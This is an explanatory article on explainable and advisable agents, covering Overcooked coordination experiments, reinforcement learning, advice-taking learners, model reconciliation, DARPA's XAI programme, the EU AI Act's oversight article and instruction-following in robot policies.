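# Explainable and advisable agents: how explanations help people direct learned policies

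## Learned agents, explanations and advice: the basic terms

Explainable and advisable agents are programs or robots that work alongside people, give some account of why they act as they do, and change their behaviour when someone tells them to. An *explanation* is information about why an agent acts as it does, or what it will do next, in a form a person can use. *Advice* is information a person gives an agent to change its behaviour. It can be a judgement on what the agent just did, an instruction, a reason, a rule or a direct edit. Researchers pair the two because they expect explanations to help people give better advice. For example, someone who knows why a warehouse robot keeps blocking the aisle should have a better idea of what to tell it.

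Explanations and advice matter because many current agents learn their behaviour from rewards or from recordings of people, which produces a large array of numbers in a neural network. The network often works well, but it contains no rule that a person could find and rewrite to fix a mistake, as an engineer could in a robot with hand-written rules.

### Two cooks in a kitchen

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, to test how well agents coordinate with people. Two cooks share a kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, tip it into a dish and serve it, and each delivery earns both of them 20 points. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever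 is in front of it, such as by picking up an onion or setting one down. The rules are quick to learn, but playing well together is harder because the cooks get in each other's way and either of them could do most of the jobs. The game remains a standard test bed, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still reports results on the original five kitchens.

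In one of those kitchens, Coordination Ring, the floor runs round a central counter. A human player may well see that if they put an onion on the counter for their partner to pick up from the other side, nobody has to walk round. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, tried this with an agent that Carroll's team had released. The agent froze for about 80 per cent of the remaining game before it put an onion in the pot, and the pair scored nothing. When the human stopped using the counter and walked clockwise round the ring, fetching and carrying alone while the agent did the same, the pair scored 40.

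Paleja and colleagues chose these single games as an illustration, so they don't show how often agents fail in this way, but they do show the difficulties a human partner can face. Passing ingredients can raise the score considerably. In another kitchen, designed to reward sharing, two scripted cooks who passed ingredients to each other scored 408, while two who worked separately scored 306.

### How the agent came to work alone

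In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, guided by a score. At each time step the agent is in a *state*, s, which in this game includes where both cooks stand, what they hold, how full the pots are and what lies on the counters. It takes an *action*, a, and receives a *reward*, which in this game is 20 for a served soup. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) writes the policy as π, where π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Learning means changing π so that the agent collects as much reward as possible over the long run.

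Making a soup takes dozens of steps, so the reward for a good move arrives late. The *Q-value* of action a in state s therefore includes future rewards. It is the expected return, or the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a in s and then follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less.

Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ Pr(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, Pr(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and V^π(s′) is the expected return from that state onwards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of a reward for each step it is delayed.

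Suppose γ is 0.99, the pot needs one more onion, and the human has just left one on the counter next to the agent. If taking it leads to a served soup in 30 steps, the soup is worth 20 × 0.99³⁰, or about 14.8, when the agent chooses. If walking to the onion dispenser instead adds 12 steps, the soup is worth about 13.1. An agent with accurate Q-values would take the onion from the counter.

No agent starts with accurate Q-values. In Q-learning, one of the basic algorithms, it corrects its estimates after every step:

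Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket compares the old estimate with a new one, the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. If α were 0.1, an agent that had valued the onion on the counter at 10 and then reached a state worth 14.9 would raise its estimate to about 10.5. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly. Carroll's team used one of these for its reinforcement learners, but it too learns only from the reward.

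The probability of the next state, Pr(s′ | s, a), depends on the partner as well as on the agent, so the agent learns values that hold for the partner it practised with. Often that partner is a copy of itself, which is called self-play. Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents scored very well with their own copies and far worse with a program that mimicked human play. They traced the difference to the shared reward. An agent that counts on its partner to make the best move can end up with the worst outcome when the partner does something else, whereas an opponent's mistake in a competitive game helps the agent.

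*Imitation learning* needs no reward. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a program learns from recordings of people playing to output the action the person took in each state. Carroll's team recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, cloned the players, and trained a reinforcement learner with the clones as partners. When paired with real people, this learner scored higher than the self-play agents in most kitchens.

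The agent that froze in front of the onion was of this improved kind. Paleja and colleagues suggest that such an agent may work poorly with a partner whose preferred strategy was missing from the recordings. If the recorded players seldom used the counter, their clones would not have used it either, and the agent would have had little chance to learn what an onion on the counter was for, even though nobody decided that it should ignore the counter.

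### What the cooks could tell each other

The simplest kind of explanation is a forecast of what the agent will do. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes a version of the game that shows the agent's probable next moves as arrows and icons on the screen. From "right, right, up", the human can guess that the agent is taking an onion to the top-left pot. The arrows show where the agent is going but not why. A fuller explanation would give the agent's rule, which is to walk to the onion dispenser when its hands are empty and a pot has room, regardless of what is on the counter.

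Paleja and colleagues could show people rules of that sort because they trained some agents whose policy was a small decision tree, with questions about the kitchen at the branches and actions such as "get an onion" at the tips. A policy whose structure a person can read is called an *interpretable policy*. People can't read a neural network this way, so a separate method has to produce a *post hoc* explanation of it, and that method can get the network wrong. An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually determined the agent's behaviour. A person who relies on an unfaithful explanation will make plans based on a mistaken idea of how the agent chooses its actions.

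Whatever its form, an explanation has to change the human's *mental model*, their working understanding of how the agent behaves and why. A player who sees the agent freeze may conclude that the program has crashed, until an explanation shows that the agent doesn't take the counter into account. The player then knows what to correct and could do so in several ways.

| Form of advice | In the kitchen | What remains to work out |
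|---|---|---|
| Judgement (*evaluative feedback*) | A press of a "bad" button while the agent stands still | Which action was at fault, and what to do instead |
| Instruction | "Pick up that onion" | Whether the same holds next time |
| Reason | "Walking round the ring wastes time" | Which actions would save the time |
| Rule | "If there is an onion on the counter and a pot has room, take it" | What "on the counter" corresponds to in the agent's inputs |
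| Edit | A new branch in the decision tree | Whether the person has put the branch in the right place |

Najar and Chetouani sort such signals by how much they depend on the state in which the person gives them. *General advice*, such as the rule in the table, contains everything the agent needs and can be given before the game starts. *Contextual advice*, such as "pick up that onion", makes sense only in the state in which it is given. They call it guidance if it concerns a coming action and feedback if it concerns a past one. They exclude demonstration, in which the person performs the task for the agent to copy, for example by taking over the agent's controls and moving the onion. Separating advice from demonstration is useful, though other authors draw the boundary elsewhere.

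The table's entry for rules raises a problem found throughout the subject, which is that a person uses a word such as "counter" while the agent has a grid of numbers or an image. *Grounding* means linking the person's word to what the agent perceives or represents. Without it, even a clear sentence has no effect. An *advisable agent* must therefore change its behaviour as the advice intends, not merely accept input.

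### Teammates and advisers

In a *human-agent team*, the person and the agent both act, over many steps, towards a shared goal. Paleja and colleagues distinguish this from *decision support*, where an AI recommends and a person decides. A program that reads an X-ray and suggests a diagnosis to a doctor is decision support. A version of the cooking game in which the human controlled both cooks and the AI only proposed moves would also be decision support.

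The two settings make different demands on an explanation. A doctor can study a recommendation and the reasons for it, then reject it before anything happens to the patient. By the time the human cook sees the agent's mistake, it has already delayed the soup, and the cook has to keep working while figuring out what went wrong. An explanation that helps people judge a recommendation at leisure may be no use to someone who is busy cooking, so results from one setting need to be tested in the other.

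The word "advice" is also ambiguous. In decision support it usually means what the AI tells the person, and some researchers train one agent to advise another. In work on advisable agents, the person advises the agent, and information from the agent to the person is called explanation. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) treats advice and explanation as two uses of one interface, a shared vocabulary that is meaningful to the human and that the system has tied to its own data. In this account, people use their mental model of the agent to choose their advice, and the agent uses explanations to correct that model. This is the clearest statement of why explaining should improve advising, but it is an argument for building such systems, and only experiments can show whether people give better advice after an explanation.

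### From the Advice Taker to advice for learners

Kambhampati and colleagues trace the ambition back to John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. McCarthy (1958) proposed a program called the Advice Taker in *Programs with Common Sense*, presented at a symposium in November 1958 (later authors cite the proceedings as 1959). The program's behaviour would be "improvable merely by making statements to it", and the person making them would need little or no knowledge of its internal workings.

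By "advice", McCarthy meant declarative sentences that give facts about the situation and a few statements of what the speaker wants. The program would store these as logical formulas, deduce their consequences, and carry out any instruction to itself that it deduced. In his example, the premises include "I am at my desk", "my car is at home", "one can walk within the home" and "one can drive within the county". From these and the wish to be at the airport, the program derives the action of walking to the car. If the speaker corrects the premise about the car to put it somewhere else, that derivation fails and the program's behaviour changes.

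McCarthy preferred declaratives to commands because their meaning depends less on their order and on what the program has already been told, so afterthoughts are easier to add. He also saw that although a network of artificial neurons could represent any behaviour, a small and interesting change at the level of ideas would have no simple counterpart in the network. Learned policies now present this difficulty. For example, one can tell a human cook to "use the counter", but nobody knows in advance which of the network's weights to alter to make the same change.

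When McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, he had not started programming it. According to Najar and Chetouani, Hayes-Roth and colleagues built the first working advice-taking system, a card-playing program, around 1981. Hayes-Roth's group also divided the process into steps that later work kept: receiving the advice, converting it into an internal representation, making that representation usable, integrating it with what the agent already knows, and judging the advice's worth.

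*Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) brought advice to a learning agent, a Q-learner whose Q-values came from a neural network. An observer watched the agent and could offer suggestions in a simple programming language at any point in training. Advice was therefore imperative again, the form McCarthy had wanted to get away from. *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)* (Nandivada, 2000), a university lecture on an earlier paper about the same method, reproduced a sample rule from a video game. Under this rule, if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north, the agent should move east, then north. The method translated each rule into extra units in the network, which raised the Q-values of the recommended moves. Ordinary reinforcement learning then continued, refining the rule along with the rest of the network.

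In the experiments Nandivada summarised, agents without advice averaged a total reward of 1.32, and agents given one of four sets of advice averaged between 1.72 and 2.01. More relevant here, the agents' behaviour changed in the direction of the advice. Advice on eliminating enemies raised the average number captured from 0.15 to 0.44, the highest of any group, and agents advised on what to do when surrounded by enemies survived longest. The final reward differed little whether the advice arrived at the start or after 2,000 episodes of training.

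Further learning also served as the judge of the advice, since experience would gradually wash out a bad rule. Torrey, Walker and colleagues (2008), in *Advice Taking and Transfer Learning*, a later paper on which Maclin and Shavlik were co-authors, made this bargain explicit. They treated advice as a soft constraint on Q-values. In the kitchen it would read: whenever an onion lies on the counter and a pot has room, the Q-value of taking it should exceed that of every other action by at least some margin β. The learner then looks for the Q-function that minimises

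ModelSize + C × DataMisfit + μ × AdviceMisfit

where the first term penalises complicated models, the second disagreement with experience and the third disagreement with the advice. The weight μ settles how far the agent will follow its adviser against its own record of rewards. In simulated soccer, one rule about when to shoot gave learners a better chance of scoring until about game 1,750 of training, after which those without advice had caught up.

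That arrangement suits an adviser who shares the goal set by the reward function and knows a quicker way to reach it, but people sometimes have other goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from Overcooked in which onion soup is the efficient choice but the human prefers to cook with tomatoes. An agent whose training partners had all pursued reward spoiled the tomato soup. If this player advised the agent to leave the onions alone, following the advice would lower the score. An agent that kept learning from the score, as Maclin and Shavlik's does, could in time unlearn what the person had asked for.

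## Why explanations are treated as a channel for human oversight

Someone who has told the agent to leave the onions alone needs a way to find out whether it will. The agent may behave well for several soups and then go back to its old habit. A faithful account of its current rule would settle the question sooner than watching, so an explanation has a use after advice as well as before it. The case for explanations as a means of oversight joins these uses into a loop:

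1. An explanation corrects the person's mental model of the agent.
2. With a more accurate model, the person aims advice better at the fault.
3. The agent changes its behaviour as the advice intends.
4. A new explanation shows whether the change has taken place, and the person advises again if it hasn't.

For the agent that froze in Coordination Ring, the loop would be complete once the agent's explanation of its rule included the onion on the counter. Each step is plausible but has its own assumptions, and evidence that one step works is not evidence that the others do.

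### Three models of one task

Kambhampati and colleagues use three models to describe the exchange. Each model covers the goals, the possible actions, and what those actions require and change.

- M^H is the person's own model: what they can do, what they prefer and what they are trying to achieve.
- M^R is the agent's model, which drives its decisions.
- M_h^R is the person's model of the agent, or what they expect it to do. This is the "mental model" of the loop above, and the one people consult when they decide what to advise.

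If the agent ignores the counter, a player who knows this will tell it to take the onion there, while a player who believes the agent sees the onion and is just slow will tell it to hurry up. Both players want the same soup, so they have the same M^H and differ only in how they think the agent works.

The framework grew out of research on how people work together. Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, argued that machines need some of the social intelligence people use with each other, including the ability to model what a partner believes and intends. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022) later generalised the framework because the existing versions could not account for all the work in the area.

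### Model reconciliation

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, gave the first step of the loop an exact form. They considered agents that plan, meaning agents that search for the cheapest sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π according to model M, and C_min(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. A robot's plan may be the best one in its own model and still puzzle the person watching, because in the person's model of the robot something cheaper seems possible:

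C(π, M^R) = C_min(M^R), but C(π, M_h^R) > C_min(M_h^R)

An explanation is then a set of corrections E to the person's model, all of them true of the robot's. It is *complete* if the plan comes out as the best one after the corrections:

C(π, M_h^R + E) = C_min(M_h^R + E)

One example is the Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, which can topple if it drives with the arm stretched out. To move a block, the robot picks it up, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about the toppling expects only three actions, so tucking looks like a waste of time. Explaining that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to correct this. No three-action plan then works in the person's model, and the robot's four actions make sense.

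The models still differ in two ways: driving also requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. The explanation omits both because the plan already looks best without them. Chakraborti's team call this a *minimally complete* explanation. Their program finds it by trying out corrections to the person's model until the plan becomes optimal. Listing all three differences would also give a complete explanation, but in a realistic task the list could be very long.

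A minimal explanation that justifies one plan may leave out what a person needs to know to advise a change. Suppose the person would like the robot to see over a table and says "tuck your arm, but stay upright". The robot can't do this, but nothing in the minimal explanation indicated that. The 2017 paper does allow the person to dispute a correction, and the dialogue may end with a change to the robot's model instead.

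*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) brings explanation even closer to advice by turning a person's "why not" question into an extra constraint on the planning problem. If someone asked why the Fetch didn't drive straight off, its planner would look for a plan without tucking and find none. An instruction to drive without tucking would impose the same constraint, so a person could use the same sentence to ask about the plan or to try to change it.

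### What happened when people read the corrections

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, an empirical study with the same main title as the earlier paper, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method on 27 people in a mock search and rescue. Each participant saw a possibly outdated map of a damaged building and the robot's proposed route. They decided whether the route was the best available or merely workable, and could ask for explanations in the form of corrections to the map. They gained 50 points for a right answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation.

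Participants who asked for an explanation mostly judged the route correctly, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But the robot never proposed an impossible route, although the researchers had warned participants of a 400-point penalty for accepting one. The study therefore supports the claim that corrections can show people why a sound plan is sound. It did not test whether corrections would help people catch a bad plan, and nobody gave the robot any advice.

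In a companion experiment, 22 people played the robot's part and explained routes to a teammate with a faulty map. Most of those who could say as much as they liked listed every difference between the maps. When asked to give as little information as possible, most gave minimal explanations like the program's. But brevity alone doesn't determine which explanation to give. The 2020 survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* reports that users value some corrections more than others, even when the theory treats them as equivalent.

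The method also assumes that the program knows M_h^R and that the person can work out the best plan from a model as well as a planner can. The rescue study casts doubt on the second assumption, because about a third of the time, participants paid for an explanation of a route that was already the best on their own map. The researchers attributed this to the effort of checking a route and to caution, which the scoring encouraged.

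A learned policy contains no list of preconditions to compare with the person's, so any corrections to the person's beliefs have to come from a post hoc approximation of the policy, which may replace true beliefs with false ones.

### After the person understands

To turn an understanding of a fault into useful advice, a person must be able to work out a remedy from the cause and express it in a vocabulary the agent shares. A player may understand that the agent ignores the counter and still give poor advice, such as "Always take onions from the counter", which would make the agent collect onions even when every pot is full.

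After receiving advice, the agent can fail by ignoring it, applying it too broadly, or losing it in later training. The explanation that confirms the change has to come from the changed policy. If a program only repeats the person's words ("I now use the counter"), the person learns that it received the advice but not whether it will follow it.

Losses at these steps compound. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a warehouse robot has ten faults, and a supervisor uses explanations to try to correct them.

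| Step | Faults still on course for repair | What went wrong with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in the policy | 10 | |
| Explanations reveal the fault | 8 | Two occur in situations that nobody asked about |
| The supervisor diagnoses it correctly | 6 | Two look like the result of something else |
| The supervisor puts the remedy into usable advice | 5 | One involves a concept the robot can't recognise |
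| The robot changes as intended | 4 | One returns after further training |

Each step loses at most a quarter of the faults that reach it, but six of the ten faults still go unfixed. Even if the explanations revealed all ten, the supervisor would fix only five instead of four, assuming the later steps succeeded at the same rates. If the robot could not take advice, the supervisor would fix none, however good the explanations were.

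A supervisor who only watched the robot might have made three of the four repairs, in which case the explanations added only one. To measure what explanations add, an experiment has to include people who receive none. If the robot's final explanations simply repeat the advice, the supervisor will count five faults as fixed and stop looking for the one that came back.

### The DARPA programme

The largest single effort behind explainable AI focused much more on the start of this loop than on its end. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran its explainable AI programme from May 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built systems that could explain themselves, and another team studied the psychology of explanation.

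*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a progress report by the programme's manager, lists six questions that a user of an opaque system would want to ask, including "Why did you do that?", "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" It also lists six things that users should be able to say once the programme has succeeded. This second list has "I know why you erred" instead of "I know how to correct an error", so the programme aimed to explain errors but left open how users would correct them.

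The measures for DARPA's explainable AI program had the same emphasis. Gunning's main headings were user satisfaction, the mental model, task performance and trust. Correctability came last, marked "Extra Credit". In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha wrote that explanations would "perhaps permit users to correct the system's mistakes", but they left correctability out of their table of measurement categories.

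In the programme's work on autonomous systems, operators would exercise control by reading the explanation after a mission and deciding which tasks to delegate next time. Someone who learns that a drone handles mountains badly can stop sending it there without changing the drone. A few teams also planned for users to correct the system itself. One at the Palo Alto Research Center, for example, included a module that test pilots could use to refine and train the system.

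By the end, advice had become more central. In the presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek, Gunning's successor, described advisable systems as "dual to explainable systems: they consume explanations and change behavior". On this view, explanations pass in both directions between person and machine. Drawing on driving research at the University of California, Berkeley, Turek also reported that advisability improved users' trust significantly beyond explanations alone. However, greater trust does not show that advice corrects what the system does. A passenger may trust a car more because it accepts advice, whether or not it then drives as the passenger intended.

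Turek's lessons from user studies, which had about 12,700 participants in total, are more directly relevant to oversight. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, which is when an overseer most needs them. But the effort of interpreting them could also make people perform worse, a serious problem for someone who has to keep working alongside the agent.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this argument a legal duty by requiring providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much.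 They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system safely.

Article 14 lists understanding and stopping a system, but not advising it, so it does not require that an overseer be able to change what the system will do next time. A robot that a supervisor understood well and could halt at any moment might satisfy the article while repeating the same mistake. The article also does not say that a system must explain each decision. It refers to the interpretation tools and methods "available", which leaves much unclear where those methods are poor.

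As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. Most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. That regulation was published on 24 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, so providers still had no finished standard for human oversight.

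### Could people oversee agents without explanations?

One worry is that a sensible-sounding explanation of a bad policy may give people false confidence, so that they stop checking it. *Autonomous Policy Explanations for Effective Human-Machine Teaming* (Tabrez, 2024) summarises several experiments that show how persuasive a robot's reasons can be. In one, a robotic arm played sudoku with people and warned them of mistakes they were about to make. The rate of irreversible mistakes was 80 per cent when the robot gave no justification and 20 per cent when it did. The robot was correct, so players were right to comply. In another experiment, justifications based on the robot's policy made people comply more and decide faster. If the robot were faulty, complying as readily would do harm.

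Tabrez recommends matching the explanation to the competence of the robot and the person. When the robot is less competent or the person is highly competent, the explanation should give information about the surroundings, which leaves people more to judge for themselves. This is sensible advice for a designer who knows how competent the robot is, but an overseer is often trying to find that out. The better safeguard is to test explanations on both faulty and sound agents and count how many faults people catch, which the rescue study did not do.

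Sceptics can also argue that tests and a stop button matter more than explanations. A test can expose a fault that no explanation mentioned, and a person can halt a robot heading for a shelf without knowing why it is going there. This seems right for preventing immediate harm, and Article 14 rightly lists the power to stop a system separately from understanding it. But stopping a robot leaves its task unfinished, and a failed test shows that something is wrong without showing what to tell the agent. The case for explanations is strongest after someone has noticed a fault and before anyone has found the remedy. Tests are better for confirming a repair, because they check what the agent does, whereas a new explanation may be as unfaithful as the old one.

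The most serious objection to relying on explanations is that people can correct an agent just by comparing its behaviours. In a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, a person watches pairs of short clips and picks the better one in each pair, and the agent learns from these choices. The person doesn't need to understand why the agent acts as it does. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that this can work in principle for any task. It suits skills that people recognise but can't easily describe, such as a smooth way of walking. For knowledge that people can state, they call comparison "wildly cumbersome", and they argue that exchanging raw images and movements puts an intolerable mental load on people.

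In Coordination Ring, for example, a person can tell the agent in one sentence to take an onion from the counter when a pot has room. To teach the same rule by comparison, they would have to judge clips with and without onions on the counter, and with full and empty pots, until the agent learned which difference mattered. But this shows only that stating a rule can be quicker than choosing between clips, because the player could state that rule after watching the agent walk past the onion, without any explanation from it. Explanations become useful when the cause of a fault isn't visible in the behaviour, as when an agent that stands still might be stuck, waiting for its partner or unaware of the onion.

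## What makes an agent advisable

Whether that one sentence about the onion saves any work depends on how advisable the agent is. An agent is advisable to the extent that it meets six conditions. Take a small delivery vehicle whose supervisor says "slow down when the road is wet":

1. The supervisor can express the advice in a form the vehicle accepts.
2. The vehicle can ground it, so that "wet" picks out the roads the supervisor has in mind.
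3. The advice reaches whatever sets the vehicle's speed.
4. It carries over to similar cases, such as a road wet from a burst pipe instead of rain.
5. It leaves unrelated behaviour alone, so the vehicle drives as before on dry roads.
6. The vehicle shows what it has understood, early enough for the supervisor to correct a misreading.

Some of these failures look identical to an outside observer. A vehicle may keep its speed on a wet road because it can't recognise that the road is wet, or because it recognises this but its speed doesn't depend on it. The first failure requires a better detector and the second requires retraining, so it helps to test the conditions separately.

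### What each kind of advice costs and conveys

Najar and Chetouani place the kinds of advice on a spectrum. At one end, the agent explores alone, guided only by a reward. At the other, a person demonstrates the task and so controls both the agent's actions and its learning. Closer to demonstration, the agent has less to discover by trial and error and the person generally has more to do.

| Advice | Example | What it tells the agent | What it costs the person |
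|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | "Bad", after a fast wet corner | Whether the last action was right | One button press, repeated until the agent happens on a better action |
| Corrective feedback | "You should have braked there" | The right action for a moment just past | Knowing the right action |
| Guidance | "Brake or steer wide" | A few actions worth trying next | Attention at the right moment |
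| Contextual instruction | "Brake now" | The one action to take, but not what makes it right | Attention, and time to speak before the moment passes |
| General constraint | "Never exceed 15 km/h on a wet road" | A limit that holds in every case it covers | Foreseeing those cases |
| General instruction | "If the road is wet, slow down" | An action together with its condition | Knowing the task, the surroundings and the agent's sensors |

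Evaluative feedback takes the least effort to give, but it is also the easiest signal to misuse. According to Najar and Chetouani, people who can give only this kind of feedback tend to use it as guidance too, rewarding the agent for what they hope it will do next, while the agent processes the reward as feedback on what it has just done. In Thomaz and Breazeal's 2006 experiments, learning improved significantly once people had a separate channel for guidance.

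Contextual instructions are easy to give, but the agent has to work out how far they apply. A person who says "Brake now" might be reacting to the water, the bend or a pedestrian. A rule includes the condition under which it applies, so the person controls how it generalises. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a compromise in which the agent asked for advice when it was uncertain, and the expert gave either an action alone or an action with the facts that justified it. Agents that received the facts learned faster and needed to ask fewer questions in similar situations.

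A learner may also lose some of what the person said. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of language-model training, sorts methods by how much of a written criticism they keep, from the full text to a single number. If training reduces "too fast, the road is wet" to −1, the learner loses both the condition (a wet road) and the remedy (slowing down).

### The case for a shared vocabulary

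The words in a rule must mean the same thing to the person and the agent, so Kambhampati and colleagues propose a shared vocabulary. They argue that an agent needs one even if it chooses its actions with a neural network that has no internal concept like "wet".

Kambhampati's team argue that without such a vocabulary, either people must learn the agent's internal representations, or both sides must exchange raw images and movements, which is laborious. Symbols that an agent invents for its own efficiency don't solve the problem, because nothing makes them match human concepts. The team want the vocabulary to supplement demonstrations and other signals, and it can also help an agent interpret them. For example, a vehicle that has the concept "wet" can guess why its supervisor braked during a demonstration.

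The first step is to collect the concepts, which users and developers can supply or a program can extract from documents about the field. Image-analysis software already names common objects and their relations in everyday scenes. Specialised work needs its own list of concepts, which several systems could share.

Each concept then needs grounding, for example by training a classifier on examples the user has marked as wet or not wet. The classifier should follow the user's sense of the word, but it will make mistakes. Suppose a wet-road detector is right 95 per cent of the time on both wet and dry roads, and one stretch in ten is wet. Out of 1,000 stretches, it will flag 95 of the 100 wet ones and 45 of the 900 dry ones. Nearly a third of the vehicle's slowdowns will happen on dry roads, even though it follows the advice perfectly. Kambhampati's team conclude that methods using these concepts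 must either tolerate such noise or check with the user.

The hardest problem is detecting that a concept is missing. If the supervisor brakes because of loose gravel and the vehicle has no concept of gravel, it may attribute the braking to the closest concept it has, such as the bend. One of the team's systems, which answers questions about an agent's plans, treats failure to find an explanation as a sign that its vocabulary is incomplete. It can then ask the person for a new concept, perhaps after highlighting the part of the image that seems to matter.

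Such detection has been studied with physical corrections, in which a person pushes a robot arm onto a better path. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), the robot learned less from a push that none of its known features could explain. This significantly reduced unintended learning and preserved performance when the push did concern a known feature. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extended the idea to demonstrations but found a basic limit. If the known features explain the person's behaviour fairly well, the robot treats the effect of a missing one as slight noise, as could happen if gravel lay mostly on bends. Only varied examples, including gravel on a straight road, would reveal the error.

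### When the agent registers the words but doesn't act on them

Even a correctly grounded word may have no effect on behaviour. The clearest evidence comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested two VLAs and two related models that also learn to predict video. They kept each scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another object within reach. In simulation, the robots went for the originally named object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5 to 13.0 per cent.

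A simple classifier could identify the requested object almost perfectly from the internal activations of the two VLAs, so the instruction had not been lost. Jiang and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause, but they point out that many robot datasets pair each scene with one task. A policy can then succeed by recognising the scene. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions completed 44.6 per cent of its tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for a model that received them. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot given "xxx" as its instruction still picked up the salad dressing.

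An ordinary success rate can't reveal this problem, so Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ReSteer*, changed the robot's instruction partway through a task. Their steerability score is the share of these switches after which the robot completes the new task, averaged over many moments and tasks. Three policies that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on single tasks scored 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40.

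They also estimated how much the instruction matters with a quantity called conditional mutual information:

I(A; L | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, L)

H(A | S) is the uncertainty about the action A when only the state S is known, and H(A | S, L) is the uncertainty when the instruction L is also known. The difference between them measures how much the instruction helps predict the action. If every state in the training data comes with a single instruction, the difference is zero, and the policy can fit the data without using the instruction. Adding examples in which the same state calls for different actions under different instructions fixes this. A policy trained on such data and further trained on the robot's own successes was 2.2 times as steerable in a real kitchen as one trained only on human-operated runs.

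### Could demonstrations or free language do the job?

Advice in words depends on the adviser and the agent perceiving the same things. In a teaching experiment, *Show or Tell?* (2020) removed a piece of visual information that teacher and learner would otherwise have shared. Teachers who used chat then struggled to refer to things, and named single objects instead of giving a general rule. Demonstrations suffered less but were also less precise. A vehicle that senses the road by laser may have the same problem as those learners, because it can't perceive what a person means by "shiny".

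In the simulations in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), language was more robust than demonstrations when the teacher knew less. The results also suggested that demonstrations may be best for simple tasks. These were artificial agents that developed their own protocols, so the results are weak evidence about human teachers. Still, the two methods seem to suit different parts of the job. A supervisor can show a vehicle how to brake smoothly and tell it when to do so. Comparing clips can also teach it how to brake, but conveys a condition like "when wet" only slowly.

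Advice in unrestricted language is a more serious rival to Kambhampati's proposal, because large language models accept almost any sentence without a list of concepts. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains such models directly on written feedback, on the grounds that they can already interpret much of it. The strongest example in robotics is the model described in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) and built by the company Physical Intelligence. It followed sequences of open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms absent from its training data. It could also put dishes in the rubbish and rubbish in the dish bin, the reverse of what its data showed. People talked it through new tasks such as loading an air fryer. The researchers then used those instructions to train a policy that directed the robot about as well as the people had.

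The models in Jiang's experiment included π0.5, an earlier model in the same series, so their failures don't seem inherent to the approach. Ai and colleagues credit the improvement to varied data with detailed labels. But one of their reversals, moving food from the microwave to the fridge, worked only when another model also generated pictures of the goal.

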